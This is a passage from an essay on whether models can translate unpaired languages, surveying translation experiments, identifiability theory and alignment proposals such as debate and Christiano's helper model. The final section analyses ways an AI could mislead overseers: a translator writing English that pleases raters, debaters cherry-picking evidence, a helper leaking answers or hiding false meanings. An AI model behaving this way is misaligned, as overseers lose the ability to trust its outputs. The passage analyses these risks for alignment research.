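| Web text in both languages | 13.8 | 22.4 |

The system lost little when the matching sentences were removed, especially in French, so it did not depend on a translation of each sentence being somewhere in the text. It did need the texts in the two languages to cover similar topics. Web text was usable when both languages had it, so the collapse in the fourth row came from combining UN text in one language with web text in the other. The English halves of the UN collection shared 54.1% of their vocabulary, while the UN and web texts shared 25.7%.

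Marchisio and colleagues reran the French condition that had scored 3.9 and got 17.4. They traced the difference to the dictionary stage, which they repeated until they had ten runs. Fewer than 0.1% of the dictionary entries were correct in five of the runs, and more than 15% were correct in the other five. Only the random choices during training differed between runs. The mismatched texts therefore contained enough information to train a translator that scores 17.4, but the program failed to extract it in half the runs. For Russian, no run got more than 0.1% of the entries right.

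They also tried Sinhala and Nepali, which are closer to the cases these methods are meant for. Both languages differ from English in script and family, and the available web text was poor. The scores were 0.2 and 0.4.

Better searching would not remove every error. One of Kim and colleagues' German systems was given a headline about *vier Karten* ("four maps") that change the reader's view of Munich, and translated it as "eight things that can keep your way to the UK". The system had learned that *vier* is a number. But "four" and "eight" occur in much the same contexts in English, so its training provided little evidence for which one *vier* meant, and back-translation could not add any. Researchers can sometimes add clues from spelling, but these don't help when the languages have different alphabets.

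### Languages with no human past

Invented languages can rule out both hidden translations and a common ancestor. Kim and colleagues built a simple pair in which every word is a single letter, lower case in one language and upper case in the other. The languages have no words in common, and translating means changing the case. They trained a small network with back-translation on 100 sentences in each language. When the two cases of each letter started with the same vector, the network learned to change the case in all ten trials. When they started with separate vectors, it did so in only two of ten. The network recovered its original sentences perfectly in every trial, including the eight where it failed to learn the translation.

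Giving "a" and "A" the same vector amounts to giving the network the dictionary, so the two successes out of ten are the more relevant result for the alien text. We can't tell from such a small experiment how a large language model would do, but it shows that training can fail to find an exact correspondence between two languages even when one exists.

Codes that AI agents invent are a richer case. In *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, a sender looks at a photograph and transmits six symbols from a set of 64. A receiver uses them to pick the photograph out of ten. Training rewards the agents only for correct picks, and nobody tells them what any symbol means. After training, the receiver picked correctly 70.5% to 80.2% of the time, depending on how similar the photographs were, compared with 13.55% for untrained agents.

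The researchers then trained an unsupervised translator on the agents' messages and on English captions, without pairing any message with a caption. They scored each translation against the five human captions of the photograph and kept the best score. Average BLEU ranged from 6.1 to 9.2 across the four versions of the game. The same method scored 5.65 on a smaller set of Chinese captions and 0.07 on messages from untrained agents. The translations often named the main object, but some details were wrong. For example, one translation included "and a mouse" when there was no mouse in the photograph.

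Shared structure is the remaining explanation for these scores. The code did not exist before the game, so there were no hidden translations to learn from, and it is not related to English. But the subject matter was unusually close, because the English captions described the same collection of photographs that the agents were discussing. The agents also saw the photographs through a network that had already learned to recognise human categories of object.

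The BLEU comparison with untrained agents is weaker evidence than it appears, because a fluent caption for the wrong photograph will often share phrases with the right one, such as "a man standing in", and BLEU gives credit for them. A fairer baseline would score each translation against the captions of a different photograph. The improvement is more modest on the CLIP score, which measures how well a text fits an image. The score was 0.15 for the untrained agents, at most 0.19 for the translations and 0.29 for human captions.

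### Translations hidden in the training text

Even if nobody gives a system sentence pairs, its monolingual text may contain some. *Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation Initialized by Unsupervised Statistical Machine Translation* (2018) acknowledges that its monolingual collections could include human translations that help the system. The results of Marchisio and colleagues suggest that this benefit is small for systems that learn each language's vectors separately. A language model differs because a single training document may contain a sentence followed by its translation, and predicting the second from the first is practice at translating.

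Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023), in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, looked for such documents in the training data of PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters. They divided the data into stretches of up to 2,048 word fragments and found that 1.4% of these were bilingual and 0.34% contained at least one translated sentence. Because the data was so large, that small share still yielded more than 30 million sentence pairs, covering English and all 44 of the other languages they checked. An ordinary translation system trained on 3.3 million of the French pairs scored 37.3 BLEU, against 38.1 for one trained on the same number of pairs from a standard collection.

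The languages with more monolingual text also had more hidden translations (a correlation of 0.938). So when a language model translates French better than Nepali, its developers can't tell from this alone whether the extra French text or the extra translations helped.

To find out how much the translations mattered, Briakou and colleagues trained smaller versions of PaLM and removed parts of the training text in stages, replacing them with other text each time. The table gives average BLEU scores for translation from French, German, Spanish and Italian into English, with no examples in the prompt.

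| Training text | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 12.5 | 24.0 |
| Without detected translations | 5.1 | 22.2 |
| Without any detected bilingual text | 3.9 | 22.4 |
| Without detected non-English text | 1.1 | 17.3 |

The smaller model lost more than half its score when the translations were removed, though they had been only 0.5% of its training examples. The larger model lost about two points, but this doesn't show that larger models can connect two languages without any bilingual text, because the filtering was imperfect. In the last row, a model supposedly trained only on English could still translate from four other languages. Some foreign text must have passed the filters, and similar spelling may also have helped, since the model could do this only for languages in the Latin script. If that much foreign text remained in the last condition, some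 bilingual text probably remained in the one above it.

The sentence-level filter would in any case miss translations of single words, as when an English article gives a newspaper's name and then its Chinese title in brackets. In *The Reasonableness Behind Unreasonable Translation Capability of Large Language Model*, Fu, Liu and colleagues (2024) collected such cases from web text and used them to further train a small model, BLOOM-560m. They measured its English-to-Chinese translations with COMET, a neural network trained to rate translations.

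| Further training on | COMET | Same amount of random web text |
|---|---|---|
| Text with translated sentences | 69.27 | 61.80 |
| Text with translated words | 71.82 | 67.55 |

Translated words were about as useful as translated sentences, and far more common. The Chinese part of the collection yielded 659,456 training sequences with translated words and 432 with translated sentences. This may be why removing whole translated sentences from PaLM's data hurt the larger model so little.

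Fu and colleagues then deleted every English letter from the Chinese text and every Chinese character from the English text. They trained a new model of the same size on the result. It was too weak to write readable translations, so they measured its perplexity on correct Chinese translations. If including the English sentence lowers the perplexity of its Chinese translation, the model must be using information from the English.

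| Model | Chinese sentence alone | With the English sentence and one example pair | With the English sentence and five example pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 242.68 | 200.21 | 179.54 |
| Separate layers for each language | 241.83 | 304.03 | 288.03 |
| Digits written out as words | 410.69 | 734.54 | 432.36 |

The standard model's perplexity fell from 242.68 to 179.54, a reduction of log₂(242.68 / 179.54), or about 0.43 bits per word fragment, out of 7.9. The reduction disappeared when the two languages had separate layers, and also when Fu and colleagues replaced the digits, which both languages share, with English and Chinese number words. There was no reduction in the Chinese-to-English direction.

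This experiment comes closest to the alien text, and its effect is slight. The effect may be even smaller than it looks, because the prompts with example pairs also contain Chinese sentences, and reading some Chinese news makes more Chinese news easier to predict. Pairing the same examples with the wrong English sentences would show how much of the improvement depends on translation. But the model was small, and Fu and colleagues lacked the resources to train it fully, so a large model might learn much more from the same kind of text. The dependence on digits is a problem for the alien case, where the two languages would share no symbols.

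### Learning from a grammar book

Language models can also translate a language they have hardly seen if the prompt includes teaching materials. NLP News' *True Zero-shot MT* describes an early test with Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence online. The models received a word list, some sentence pairs and a grammar book. For comparison, one of the researchers learned from the same materials, first spending more than ten hours reading the grammar. He did better than every model in the original test. In early 2024 Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could process the whole book at once, came close to his level.

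Grammar books contain translated example sentences, so a model might ignore the explanations and learn from the examples. Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot (2025), in *Explicit Learning and the LLM in Machine Translation*, tested the two separately, using French and Latin disguised with a cipher. The cipher replaces each letter with another letter or a pair of letters, which makes the words unrecognisable but keeps their endings regular. The French *cheval* ("horse") might become *jeugzorc*, and its plural *chevaux* would then be *jeugzorvàt*. A model that adds the usual plural ending would write *jeugzorcçà* instead. Every prompt included dictionary entries for the words in the test. Some prompts added the grammar's explanation of the rule, and others only its translated examples. Most of the test words appeared nowhere in the grammar, so the model had to apply the rule itself.

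Marmonier and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, could learn from the explanations, but less well as the grammar became more complex. Training it on worked solutions helped considerably, but not with more complex or unfamiliar kinds of grammar. An earlier study of Kalamang found that explanations had no significant advantage over translated examples.

These results aren't evidence about whether monolingual text is enough, because someone who knew both languages had to write the dictionary and the grammar. No such person exists for Klingon or for the alien message.

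### Missing knowledge or the wrong prompt

PaLM could already translate, but an unsuitable prompt hid much of this ability. When Briakou and colleagues asked for translations out of English in the usual way, with the language's English name and a colon ("French:"), PaLM wrote in the right language only 69.1% of the time. When they used the language's own name ("Français:"), this rose to 97.2%. The average score on chrF, which compares sequences of characters with a reference translation, rose from 31.1 to 45.0. With five example translations in the prompt, both versions scored 50.3.

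Kim and colleagues' failures were of the other kind. A network pretrained on only 10,000 sentences never became a reasonable translator, however much back-translation they used, but for one pretrained on 20 million, back-translation with 100,000 sentences was enough for a score of 20. The second network had learned most of what it needed before it practised translating, while the first had nothing for the later training to bring out. The models that Fu and colleagues trained on purified text look more like the first network, since they produced nothing readable even with examples in the prompt.

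Developers with an alien text would find it hard to make this distinction. Briakou and colleagues found the better prompt by looking at what came before the hidden translations in PaLM's training data, and they knew it was better because they had reference translations. The alien text would contain no translations to imitate, and nobody could write five example translations for the prompt. If the model responded with fluent English about the wrong subject, its developers would not know whether to change the prompt, train the model differently or give up.

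On present evidence, fluency in both languages is not enough by itself. The agents' codes show that shared structure can be enough to translate some meaning between unrelated languages without hidden translations, at least when both sides describe the same photographs. The higher scores came from related languages with closely matched texts, and language models also benefited from accidental translations. Developers can't arrange any of these conditions for a message from another star. A better search might still help, because several apparent failures between human languages became partial successes when researchers changed only the random starting point.

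## When does unpaired text determine a single translation?

Some of the failures between human languages were failures of search, but even a perfect search might leave more than one possible translator. Suppose a computer could try every translator from Klingon into English and discard those that don't fit the text. If only one remained, better training might find it, but if several remained, no amount of training on the same text could choose between them.

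### Counting the keys that fit

Codebreakers face a simple version of this question, which Claude Shannon studied in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949). In a simple substitution cipher, the sender rearranges the alphabet and replaces each letter of a message with the one now in its place. The rearrangement is the key. Someone who intercepts XYZ can't tell whether the message was CAT or DOG, because one key turns CAT into XYZ and another turns DOG into XYZ. The longer the message, the fewer keys decrypt it into readable English. The unicity distance is the approximate length beyond which only one plausible decryption remains.

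There are 26! possible keys, so it takes H = log₂(26!) ≈ 88.4 bits to identify one. The evidence comes from the redundancy of English. If all 26 letters were equally likely everywhere, each would carry log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits. Lin (2024), in *Revisiting Unicity Distance*, uses the customary estimate that a letter of real English carries only 1.5 bits, since the context makes it partly predictable. The difference, D ≈ 3.2 bits per letter, is the redundancy. A random string of N letters has a chance of about 2^(−ND) of being readable English, so the expected number of wrong keys that give a readable result is:

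wrong keys that fit ≈ 2^(H − ND)

| Letters intercepted | Expected number of wrong keys that fit |
|---|---|
| 10 | about 9 × 10¹⁶ |
| 20 | about 22 million |
| 28 | about 0.4 |
| 40 | about 10⁻¹² |

The number passes one at N = H / D = 88.4 / 3.2, or about 28 letters.

Lin compared this estimate with passages from six novels, treating them as the only possible messages. More than 99% of the passages were unique at 18 letters. Part of the gap probably arises because the formula counts keys rather than messages. ATTACKATDAWN uses only seven different letters, so only 31.6 of the key's 88.4 bits affect its ciphertext, and keys that differ only in the other letters give the same reading. A codebreaker who had to consider all possible English text would also face more candidates than six novels provide.

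A substitution cipher preserves only the pattern of repeated letters. EYE and DID have the same pattern, and TOO has a different one. Every message with the right pattern explains the ciphertext equally well, so the codebreaker has to choose the one someone would most plausibly write. This requires a prior, a ranking of messages by plausibility that does not depend on the ciphertext.

For a foreign language, the translator corresponds to the key of a cipher. There are 100,000! word-for-word translators between two vocabularies of 100,000 words, so identifying one takes about 1.5 million bits. If a five-letter English word carries 7.5 bits out of a possible 16.6, each word supplies about 9 bits of redundancy. By Shannon's formula, about 170,000 words of text (roughly two novels) would then be enough to identify the translator, leaving aside rare words that never occur in the text. This estimate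 assumes that Klingons write exactly what English speakers write, in the same word order but with different words, so it doesn't cover a people who write about other things.

### The mermaid and the prior

*A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2022) addresses this harder case. Its motivating example is sperm whales, whose clicks may share little structure with human language and don't cover every topic humans discuss.

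They first needed a definition of a correct translation. They imagine a mermaid who is fluent in both English and the whales' language, and define the correct translation of a text x as the one she would give, written f⋆(x). Where English has no words for what the whales mean, she might write "(something about echolocation)". The learner searches a family Θ of possible translators, and the error of a translator f_θ is the probability that it disagrees with her on a randomly chosen text:

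err(θ) = Pr[f_θ(x) ≠ f⋆(x)]

Nobody can compute this error, since there is no mermaid. It gives the theory something to prove theorems about.

The learner has whale texts x₁, …, x_m and a prior ρ, which assigns each English text y a plausibility ρ(y). A language model can serve as the prior, and a prompt can adapt it to the speaker. GPT-3 rated "I just ate a giant cheeseburger" about 13 times more probable than the same sentence about a giant squid. After the prompt "A sperm whale said:", it rated the squid sentence more than 5,000 times more probable than the cheeseburger sentence.

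The learner then chooses the translator whose outputs are most plausible overall:

θ̂ = argmin over θ in Θ of Σᵢ log [1 / ρ(f_θ(xᵢ))]

The main theory also requires every translator to be one-to-one, so that different whale texts get different translations. Without this condition, a translator could score best by turning everything into the most plausible English text, perhaps "Hello".

This rule can expose mistakes because one translator has to handle every text. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a whale that has just come back from the reef and reports many sea turtles there. Suppose a translator renders "reef" as "ocean basin" in the first paragraph only. The opening is about as plausible as before, but the paragraphs no longer fit together, and GPT-3 assigned the whole text a probability about 10,000 times lower than that of the correct translation. Making the same mistake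 in both paragraphs removes the inconsistency but places the turtles in a deep basin, and the text is still about 1,000 times less probable than the correct one. To keep its output plausible, the translator would also have to replace "turtles" with something else, and then change whatever the whales say about turtles elsewhere.

### One puzzle with a solution and one without

Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate the idea with four English sentences and three Welsh ones, none of them paired. Mysidacea are small crustaceans.

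| English | Welsh |
|---|---|
| sharks eat salmon | *bwytaodd siarc siarc* |
| salmon eat herring | *bwytaodd eog bennog* |
| sharks eat sharks | *bwytaodd siarc eog* |
| herring eat mysidacea | |

*Bwytaodd* occurs in every Welsh sentence and "eat" in every English one, so they probably correspond. *Siarc* occurs twice in one sentence, and only "sharks" does this in English. *Eog* is the only other animal word that appears with *siarc*, which makes it "salmon", and *bennog* must then be "herring", which salmon eat. The eater must come before the eaten in Welsh, because otherwise *bwytaodd siarc eog* would mean that salmon eat sharks, which no English sentence supports. Of the 24 ways to assign three of the four English animals to the Welsh words, only this one makes all three Welsh sentences plausible.

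It is nearly right, but *bwytaodd* is past tense ("ate"), and the English sentences contain no past tense that could have suggested this.

If sharks instead eat sharks, salmon and herring, and the texts mention nothing else, the Welsh sentences become *bwytaodd siarc siarc*, *bwytaodd siarc eog* and *bwytaodd siarc bennog*.

| Welsh word | Translator A | Translator B |
|---|---|---|
| *siarc* | sharks | sharks |
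| *eog* | salmon | herring |
| *bennog* | herring | salmon |

Both translators produce the same three English sentences, all of them true, so the rule gives them the same score. Their scores would stay equal even with a million more Welsh sentences about these three facts. One new fact about one of the two fish would be enough to tell the translators apart, if it appeared in both languages.

Real languages have words that come close to this. Goldwasser and colleagues mention "left" and "right", which a translator could swap throughout while making few of its outputs impossible. They call a translator a γ-plausible ambiguity if the prior rules out at most a fraction γ of its outputs. A translator outside this group produces an impossible text more than a fraction γ of the time, so it survives m random texts with a probability below (1 − γ)^m, which is at most e^(−γm). To eliminate all such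 translators with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the learner needs

m ≥ (1/γ) ln(|Θ| / δ)

texts, where |Θ| is the number of translators in the family. With 100,000 translators, γ = 1% and 99% confidence, this comes to about 1,600 texts. If swapping two words never produces an impossible text, then γ = 0 for that swap and no amount of text is enough.

### Two error bounds

Goldwasser and colleagues analysed two invented models of language to estimate how often such ambiguities remain. They did not intend either model to describe a real language accurately.

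In the knowledge-graph model, every text states that one thing bears a certain relation to another, as in the shark puzzle. English has n nouns, and each possible statement about a pair of them belongs to English with probability p. The source language has words for r of the same things. For each possible statement about these, the source language copies English with probability α. Otherwise it includes the statement with probability p, regardless of English. So α measures the common ground, from 0 for none to 1 for complete agreement. With a probability of at least 99%, the most plausible translator satisfies

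err(θ̂) ≤ O( log n / (α² d) + (1/α) √(r log n / m) )

Here m is the number of source sentences the learner sees, and d = pr is the average number of statements that begin with a given source noun. The O means the bound holds up to a constant factor.

The second term shrinks as the learner sees more sentences. The first does not depend on m, so it covers ambiguities that remain even with unlimited text. The first term falls as d rises, so a richer language needs less common ground. A translator must choose one of n nouns for each of r words, which takes about r log n bits, and the source language supplies about pr² statements as evidence. Doubling r therefore roughly doubles the information needed but quadruples the evidence.

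The factor α² reflects how hard it is to recognise a wrong translation when the two languages disagree about the facts. A correctly translated statement is missing from English with probability (1 − α)(1 − p), and a wrongly translated one with probability 1 − p. If p = 0.5 and α = 1, these are 0% and 50%, so a single missing statement shows that the translator is wrong. If α = 0.2, they are 40% and 50%, and it takes many statements to tell a correct translator from a wrong one. If the common ground α is halved, each noun needs about four times as many connections to keep the first term the same.

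The "common nonsense" model makes no assumption about the structure of the source language. There is a set P of English texts, and the mermaid's translations form a subset T of it. A random fraction α of all English texts is then nonsense, and disappears from both sets. Goldwasser and colleagues think of things nobody would say in any language, such as "I died 3 times tomorrow". Again with a probability of at least 99%,

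err(θ̂) ≤ O( log |Θ| / (α · min(m, |T|)) )

where |Θ| is the number of translators in the family and |T| is the number of texts in T. Suppose that a translator is wrong on a share ε of the source texts. Each wrong output has a chance of about α of being nonsense, so the translator survives m texts with a probability of about e^(−αεm). To eliminate |Θ| candidates, this has to be below about 1/|Θ|, which gives an error of ln |Θ| / (αm) for the survivors. Once the learner has seen the whole language, more text brings no new evidence, so |T| replaces m. A language with ten times as many different texts therefore needs only a tenth of the common nonsense, provided that the learner sees enough of them and that translators remain equally simple.

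Goldwasser and colleagues also proved a nearly matching lower bound. For some families no larger than Θ, no algorithm can beat this error rate by more than a constant factor. The proof constructs about log |Θ| independent swaps, and the random removal of nonsense fails to expose many of them.

With parallel data, the corresponding bound is about (1/m) log |Θ|. In this model, the lack of translations therefore increases the bound by only a factor of 1/α, as long as the language is large enough. In Kim and colleagues' experiments with real languages, the lack of translations did far more harm. Goldwasser and colleagues' bounds leave out the difficulty of finding the best translator, which may explain part of the difference.

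### How far the bounds reach

The O hides large constants. In the full theorem for the knowledge-graph model, the part that does not depend on m is

64 ln(6nʳ/δ) / (α² p (1 − p)² r²)

With 1,000 nouns in each language, half of all statements present, complete agreement and δ = 1%, the bound on the error rate is about 3.5, which guarantees nothing because an error rate can't exceed 1. With 10,000 nouns, the bound is 0.47. The theorem therefore describes how the error should change with the size of the language and the amount of common ground, but it doesn't guarantee that a translator is accurate for a vocabulary of ordinary size.

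The experiments test the same trends on languages small enough to try every possible translator. For the knowledge-graph model, Goldwasser and colleagues used ten English nouns and up to ten source nouns. With nine source nouns, there are 3,628,800 translators. The best-scoring translator made fewer errors as α increased and as more sentences arrived. With α held at 0.5, error was lower for languages with more source nouns.

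The experiment on the common nonsense model used 100,000 source sentences, a million English sentences and 100,000 candidate translators, and discarded every translator that turned a sampled sentence into nonsense. As predicted, error fell with more samples and more nonsense. When half the English sentences are nonsense (α = 0.5), about 17 samples should bring the expected number of incorrect translators remaining below one, compared with about 110 at α = 0.1. But the incorrect translators were random one-to-one maps, so they were wrong on almost every sentence. None was nearly correct, like a translator that gets everything right except "left" and "right". Training on real text could easily produce translators like that, and they would be much harder to eliminate.

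The theory also assumes that the mermaid's translator belongs to the family being searched. Her note about echolocation already causes trouble, because she would presumably write it for many different whale texts, and the main theorems allow only one-to-one translators. Goldwasser and colleagues sketch a version without this restriction, which minimises the average of

− log ρ(f_θ(x)) − (1/λ) log φ_θ(x | f_θ(x))

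where φ_θ is the probability of recovering the source text from its translation. A λ close to zero forces the translation to preserve everything. A very large λ lets it preserve nothing, and everything becomes "Hello" again. They offer no error bound for the values in between, where a useful translator with explanations and omissions would have to lie.

If the family of translators is too large, it contains translators that turn the source texts into any plausible English, and the bounds become meaningless. Goldwasser and colleagues argue that translators can be fairly simple, since translating doesn't require knowing that calves nurse from their mothers, as writing realistic text does. They cite a leading multilingual translator with 5 billion parameters, compared with 175 billion for GPT-3. But 5 billion parameters at 16 bits each is still 80 billion bits, and at that size, with α = 0.5,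 the full common-nonsense bound drops below 1 only after more than 600 billion source texts. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest tightening the bound by counting only the translators that an ordinary supervised program could learn from a limited number of examples, but leave the details to future work.

A good prior matters at least as much. GPT-3 gave "The calf nursed from its mother" more than 1,000 times the probability of the same sentence with "father". That helps when translating whales. But if the speakers were aliens whose fathers nurse the young, the prior would favour a translator that swaps the words for "mother" and "father", and each further passage about nursing would strengthen the mistake. Only passages where the swap sounds odd for other reasons, perhaps ones about giving birth, would count against it. The rule therefore works worst on the statements that would most surprise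 an English reader, which are a large part of the reason for wanting a translation.

Finding the most plausible translator is intractable in the worst case, and Goldwasser and colleagues did it only for tiny languages, by trying every candidate. Even a successful search might be hard to recognise. They point out that the prior can predict translations well if they match it closely, whether or not they are correct. Two beings could converse through a wrong translator and both find the conversation natural.

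### Symmetry beyond words

Research on unsupervised speech recognition, in which a system learns to transcribe speech from recordings and unrelated text in the same language, has reached similar conditions. *Unsupervised Speech Recognition at the Syllable Level* (2026) likens the task to decipherment and notes that it has no unique solution in general. Earlier work showed that the solution is unique if the learner knows the syllable boundaries and the language meets some mild conditions. *Sequence-Level Unsupervised Training in Speech Recognition* (2026) shows that it is sufficient for the model to have the same structure as the true relation between sounds and labels and for the labels to be distinguishable. If replacing one label with another leaves the probability of every label sequence unchanged, no method can recover which sound belongs to which label. This is the same problem as with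 salmon and herring, although speech recognition is otherwise much easier because the text follows the same statistics as the speech.

In *Identifiable alignment of unpaired representations*, Syrota, Lopez I Serrano and colleagues (2026) prove a more general result about the internal representations of two models trained on the same kind of data. They ask when each item's representation in one model can be matched to its representation in the other without any known pairs. Without pairs, one can compare only how far apart the representations lie and how densely they fill each region. They measure distance by how much the data itself changes between two representations, so that both models agree on the distances. They prove that the correct map is then unique if and only if the data has no symmetry, meaning that no rearrangement preserves both distances and densities except leaving everything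 in place.

If points are spread evenly over a sphere, every rotation leaves their distribution and the distances between them unchanged, so unpaired data can't show which rotation is the correct translation. If the points cluster around one centre, rotations about that centre remain indistinguishable. Three clusters of different sizes in general positions have no such symmetry. In tests with separate samples for the two models, a matching program recovered the true rotation of a three-cluster sphere to within 5°, but failed on the other two spheres however many points it used.

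Syrota and colleagues also show that exact symmetry is exceptional. An arbitrarily small change to the density can destroy all its symmetries, and if a density has none, no sufficiently small change can create one. This suggests that the solution is usually unique, but data can still be nearly symmetric. When they aligned models of celebrity photographs, 28 of 35 attempts succeeded, and in every failure the program matched faces to their mirror images. A collection of faces looks nearly the same after a left-right flip, so the data contained hardly any evidence for the correct map, even though it was unique in principle.

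These theorems don't directly cover the alien message, because they require both models to represent the same data and guarantee recovery only if the program finds the best possible match. They do suggest that the program would have trouble distinguishing words or ideas whose relations to everything else are almost the same.

### Quine's objection

All of this assumes that a correct translation exists, an assumption the philosopher W. V. Quine challenged in his 1960 book *Word and Object*. He imagined a linguist among speakers of an unknown language, who say "gavagai" when a rabbit runs past. The linguist can point at things and ask questions, which nobody can do with an archive of Klingon. Still, "gavagai" might mean a rabbit, an attached part of a rabbit or a brief stage in a rabbit's life, since any scene that contains one contains the others. Asking whether this gavagai is the same as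 that one doesn't help, because the linguist must first translate "same", and can translate it to suit any of these meanings. Quine held that whole sentences could also have rival translations that fit everything the speakers are disposed to say, and that no further fact makes one of them right.

According to Quine, some choices between translations would remain open even after we had seen every photograph and asked every question, and there would be no fact about which translation was correct, even for the mermaid. Swapping "left" and "right" is a different problem, because one photograph could reveal the mistake and the mermaid would correct it at once.

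For practical purposes, it may be enough to fix a standard of correctness without settling what "gavagai" refers to in some deeper sense. Goldwasser and colleagues use the mermaid's output as that standard. They also allow a softer measure, a number from 0 to 1 for how much two English texts differ in meaning. If a competent bilingual would accept both "there is a rabbit" and "there is an attached part of a rabbit", the difference can count as zero, but if she would reject the second as a strange thing to say, the translator should avoid it.

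The reply works as long as competent bilinguals mostly agree. If two mermaids endorsed incompatible translations, developers would have to choose one, and the error rate would measure agreement with that choice. The prior settles similar choices, since it gives "rabbit" a higher probability simply because English speakers talk about rabbits. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that interpreters have to assume that speakers are mostly right about the world as the interpreters see it. A plausibility prior builds in much the same assumption.

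## Can human feedback, debate or a trained explainer supply the missing signal?

When several translators are consistent with the text, alignment researchers would usually look to human judgement for more evidence. But people can read only the English half of a Klingon translation, so a proposal has to give them something else to judge.

### Rating translations

Human feedback relies on a second model, the reward model r, to predict which output a rater will prefer. For two English translations, a and b, of a Klingon sentence x, the prediction is typically

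P(rater picks a) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, a) − r(x, b)))

A rater who can't read Klingon will make the same choice whatever the Klingon text means. The reward model can therefore predict raters' choices just as well without using that meaning, and the translator gets the highest reward by writing English that raters like.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) studied a milder case, in which people had to say which of two blog posts a man had written. Five annotators were right on about 60% of the test pairs, and on 53.8% of the 48 pairs they labelled as examples for a language model. The model reached about 80% accuracy with correctly labelled examples, and less with the annotators' labels. More labels from such raters will help if their mistakes are random, because the errors partly cancel out. Raters who know no Klingon are no better than chance at choosing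 the correct one of two equally plausible translations, so collecting more of their ratings adds nothing.

### Debating what a word means

In a debate, two models argue for different answers and a human judge picks the winner. The judge doesn't have to know the answer, because the debaters can break their disagreement into smaller questions until they reach one the judge can check.

In Christiano's example, two models debate whether the Klingon word "qapla" means "great success" or "minor success". They can cite passages that contain the word, but each passage is only weak evidence. Suppose each one fits "great success" 2% better than "minor success". Over 500 independent passages, the combined odds are 1.02⁵⁰⁰, or about 20,000 to 1. A judge who reads only five gets odds of 1.02⁵, or about 1.1 to 1, and each model will pick the five that suit its case.

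The judge can't read the passages either, so the debaters must first agree on what the rest of each phrase means, which may be as hard as the original question. Christiano also doubted that the models could list their evidence. A good Spanish translator doesn't remember all the documents that gave them their sense of a word.

One reader suggested that each debater instead write a whole English–Klingon dictionary. The judge would pick a Klingon passage at random and decide which dictionary was more helpful for understanding it. This makes the debaters responsible for every word, so a wrong meaning for "qapla" could count against a debater in a passage they didn't choose. The reader acknowledged that a debater might still try to manipulate the judge.

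Christiano thought that running many debates over full dictionaries would take too many resources, and that developers should train and evaluate the dictionary alongside the language model. He preferred a model that answers questions about meaning, because a person with a Spanish–English dictionary is a mediocre translator. He thought the best definition of "helpful for understanding" was that it helps someone predict the next word. He said these changes turn the proposal into his own.

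The same reader proposed a prompt saying that researchers had analysed a Klingon phrase and "concluded it roughly means", leaving the model to finish the sentence. Christiano replied that this would work only if the correct translation were reasonably likely to appear in English text. At best, the model would predict what human researchers would conclude after studying Klingon, so it wouldn't go beyond what people can work out themselves.

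Another reader wanted to use the Klingon model itself as the judge. Take an English passage whose opening already has a Klingon translation k. A translator T turns the rest of the passage, s, into Klingon, and the loss is how surprising the Klingon model finds the result:

L = − log p(T(s) | k)

This loss penalises some mistakes, because a sentence that makes no sense in context scores badly. But the loss depends on s only through T's output, so T can minimise it by ignoring s and writing the most predictable continuation of k. If the English captain loses the battle but Klingon captains usually win, T gets a lower loss by reporting a victory. Back-translation avoids this fault because the network has to recover the source sentence from the translation.

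### A helper that explains Klingon

The helper model that Christiano proposed would work roughly like this:

1. Train the language model on Klingon as usual, and train a helper model alongside it. The helper explains what phrases mean and can add background facts.
2. Take phrases from the Klingon text and ask a person which word comes next. The person relies on the helper to understand what the text is about.
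3. Compare the person's prediction with the actual next word, and adjust the helper to make such predictions better.
4. Give the person a Klingon sentence, a proposed translation and the same helper, and ask how good the translation is.
5. Use these ratings to train a translator by reinforcement learning.

Although nobody can grade an explanation of a Klingon phrase, anyone can grade a prediction of the next word by checking it against the archive. The scheme assumes that explanations good enough for predicting Klingon are also good enough for judging translations.

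A reader of Christiano's essay objected that a helper can aid prediction without explaining anything. Suppose the text is a list of fruit and the next word is Klingon for "pineapple". The helper could give the person that word, or falsely claim that the text is about a spiky fruit that goes on pizza. In both cases the person predicts correctly but learns nothing true about the text. Another reader thought predictions would expose many false meanings, because a misled person would often choose the wrong word, but wasn't sure this would correct enough of them.

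Training the helper to improve people's predictions would not correct a mistake that a second mistake hides. If the helper translates "qapla" as "minor success", people may be surprised that a feast follows. But if its explanation also includes the false claim that Klingons hold feasts for minor successes, people will predict the feast as well as they would with the correct translation. To prefer the correct explanation, the developers need a reason to reject the claim about feasts.

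That reason would have to come from a prior over helpers. Christiano said that the scheme depends on this prior being correct, since otherwise "the helper could just be another copy of GPT-Klingon". He had no credible way to represent a prior over complex programs. In replies to readers, he was somewhat more optimistic about translation, where a crude prior might be enough, little more than an expectation that the helper will mostly explain what terms mean. Such a prior would count against the helper that gives away the next word, but it would not distinguish between two helpers that both explain terms and differ only in which fish they call salmon.

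### Searching for notes a person would believe

Christiano had described the general method in *Learning the prior* (2020). There is a large set D of questions x with known answers y, and a second set D\* whose answers people want. Ordinarily, developers would train a network on D and run it on D\*. How it extends what it learned then depends on accidents of training, such as which solution the optimiser finds most easily. Christiano instead wanted to find background notes Z that would let a person answer the questions. The best notes maximise

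log Prior(Z) + Σ log f(y | x, Z)

Prior(Z) is how plausible a person finds the notes, and f(y | x, Z) is the probability that person would assign to the correct answer if the notes were true. The sum runs over D. Since people can't answer millions of such questions, a network learns to imitate their answers. For Klingon, D would contain passages with their next words, Z would describe the language, and D\* would contain questions about which of two translations is better.

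In *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*, Beth Barnes, who worked on the idea with Christiano, explained it with photographs of dogs. Every husky in D is standing on snow, but some in D\* are on grass. Two notes fit D equally well. One describes a husky as a large, fluffy dog resembling a wolf, and the other says that a photograph shows a husky if its lower half has many white pixels. A network might learn either, but people find the first far more plausible.

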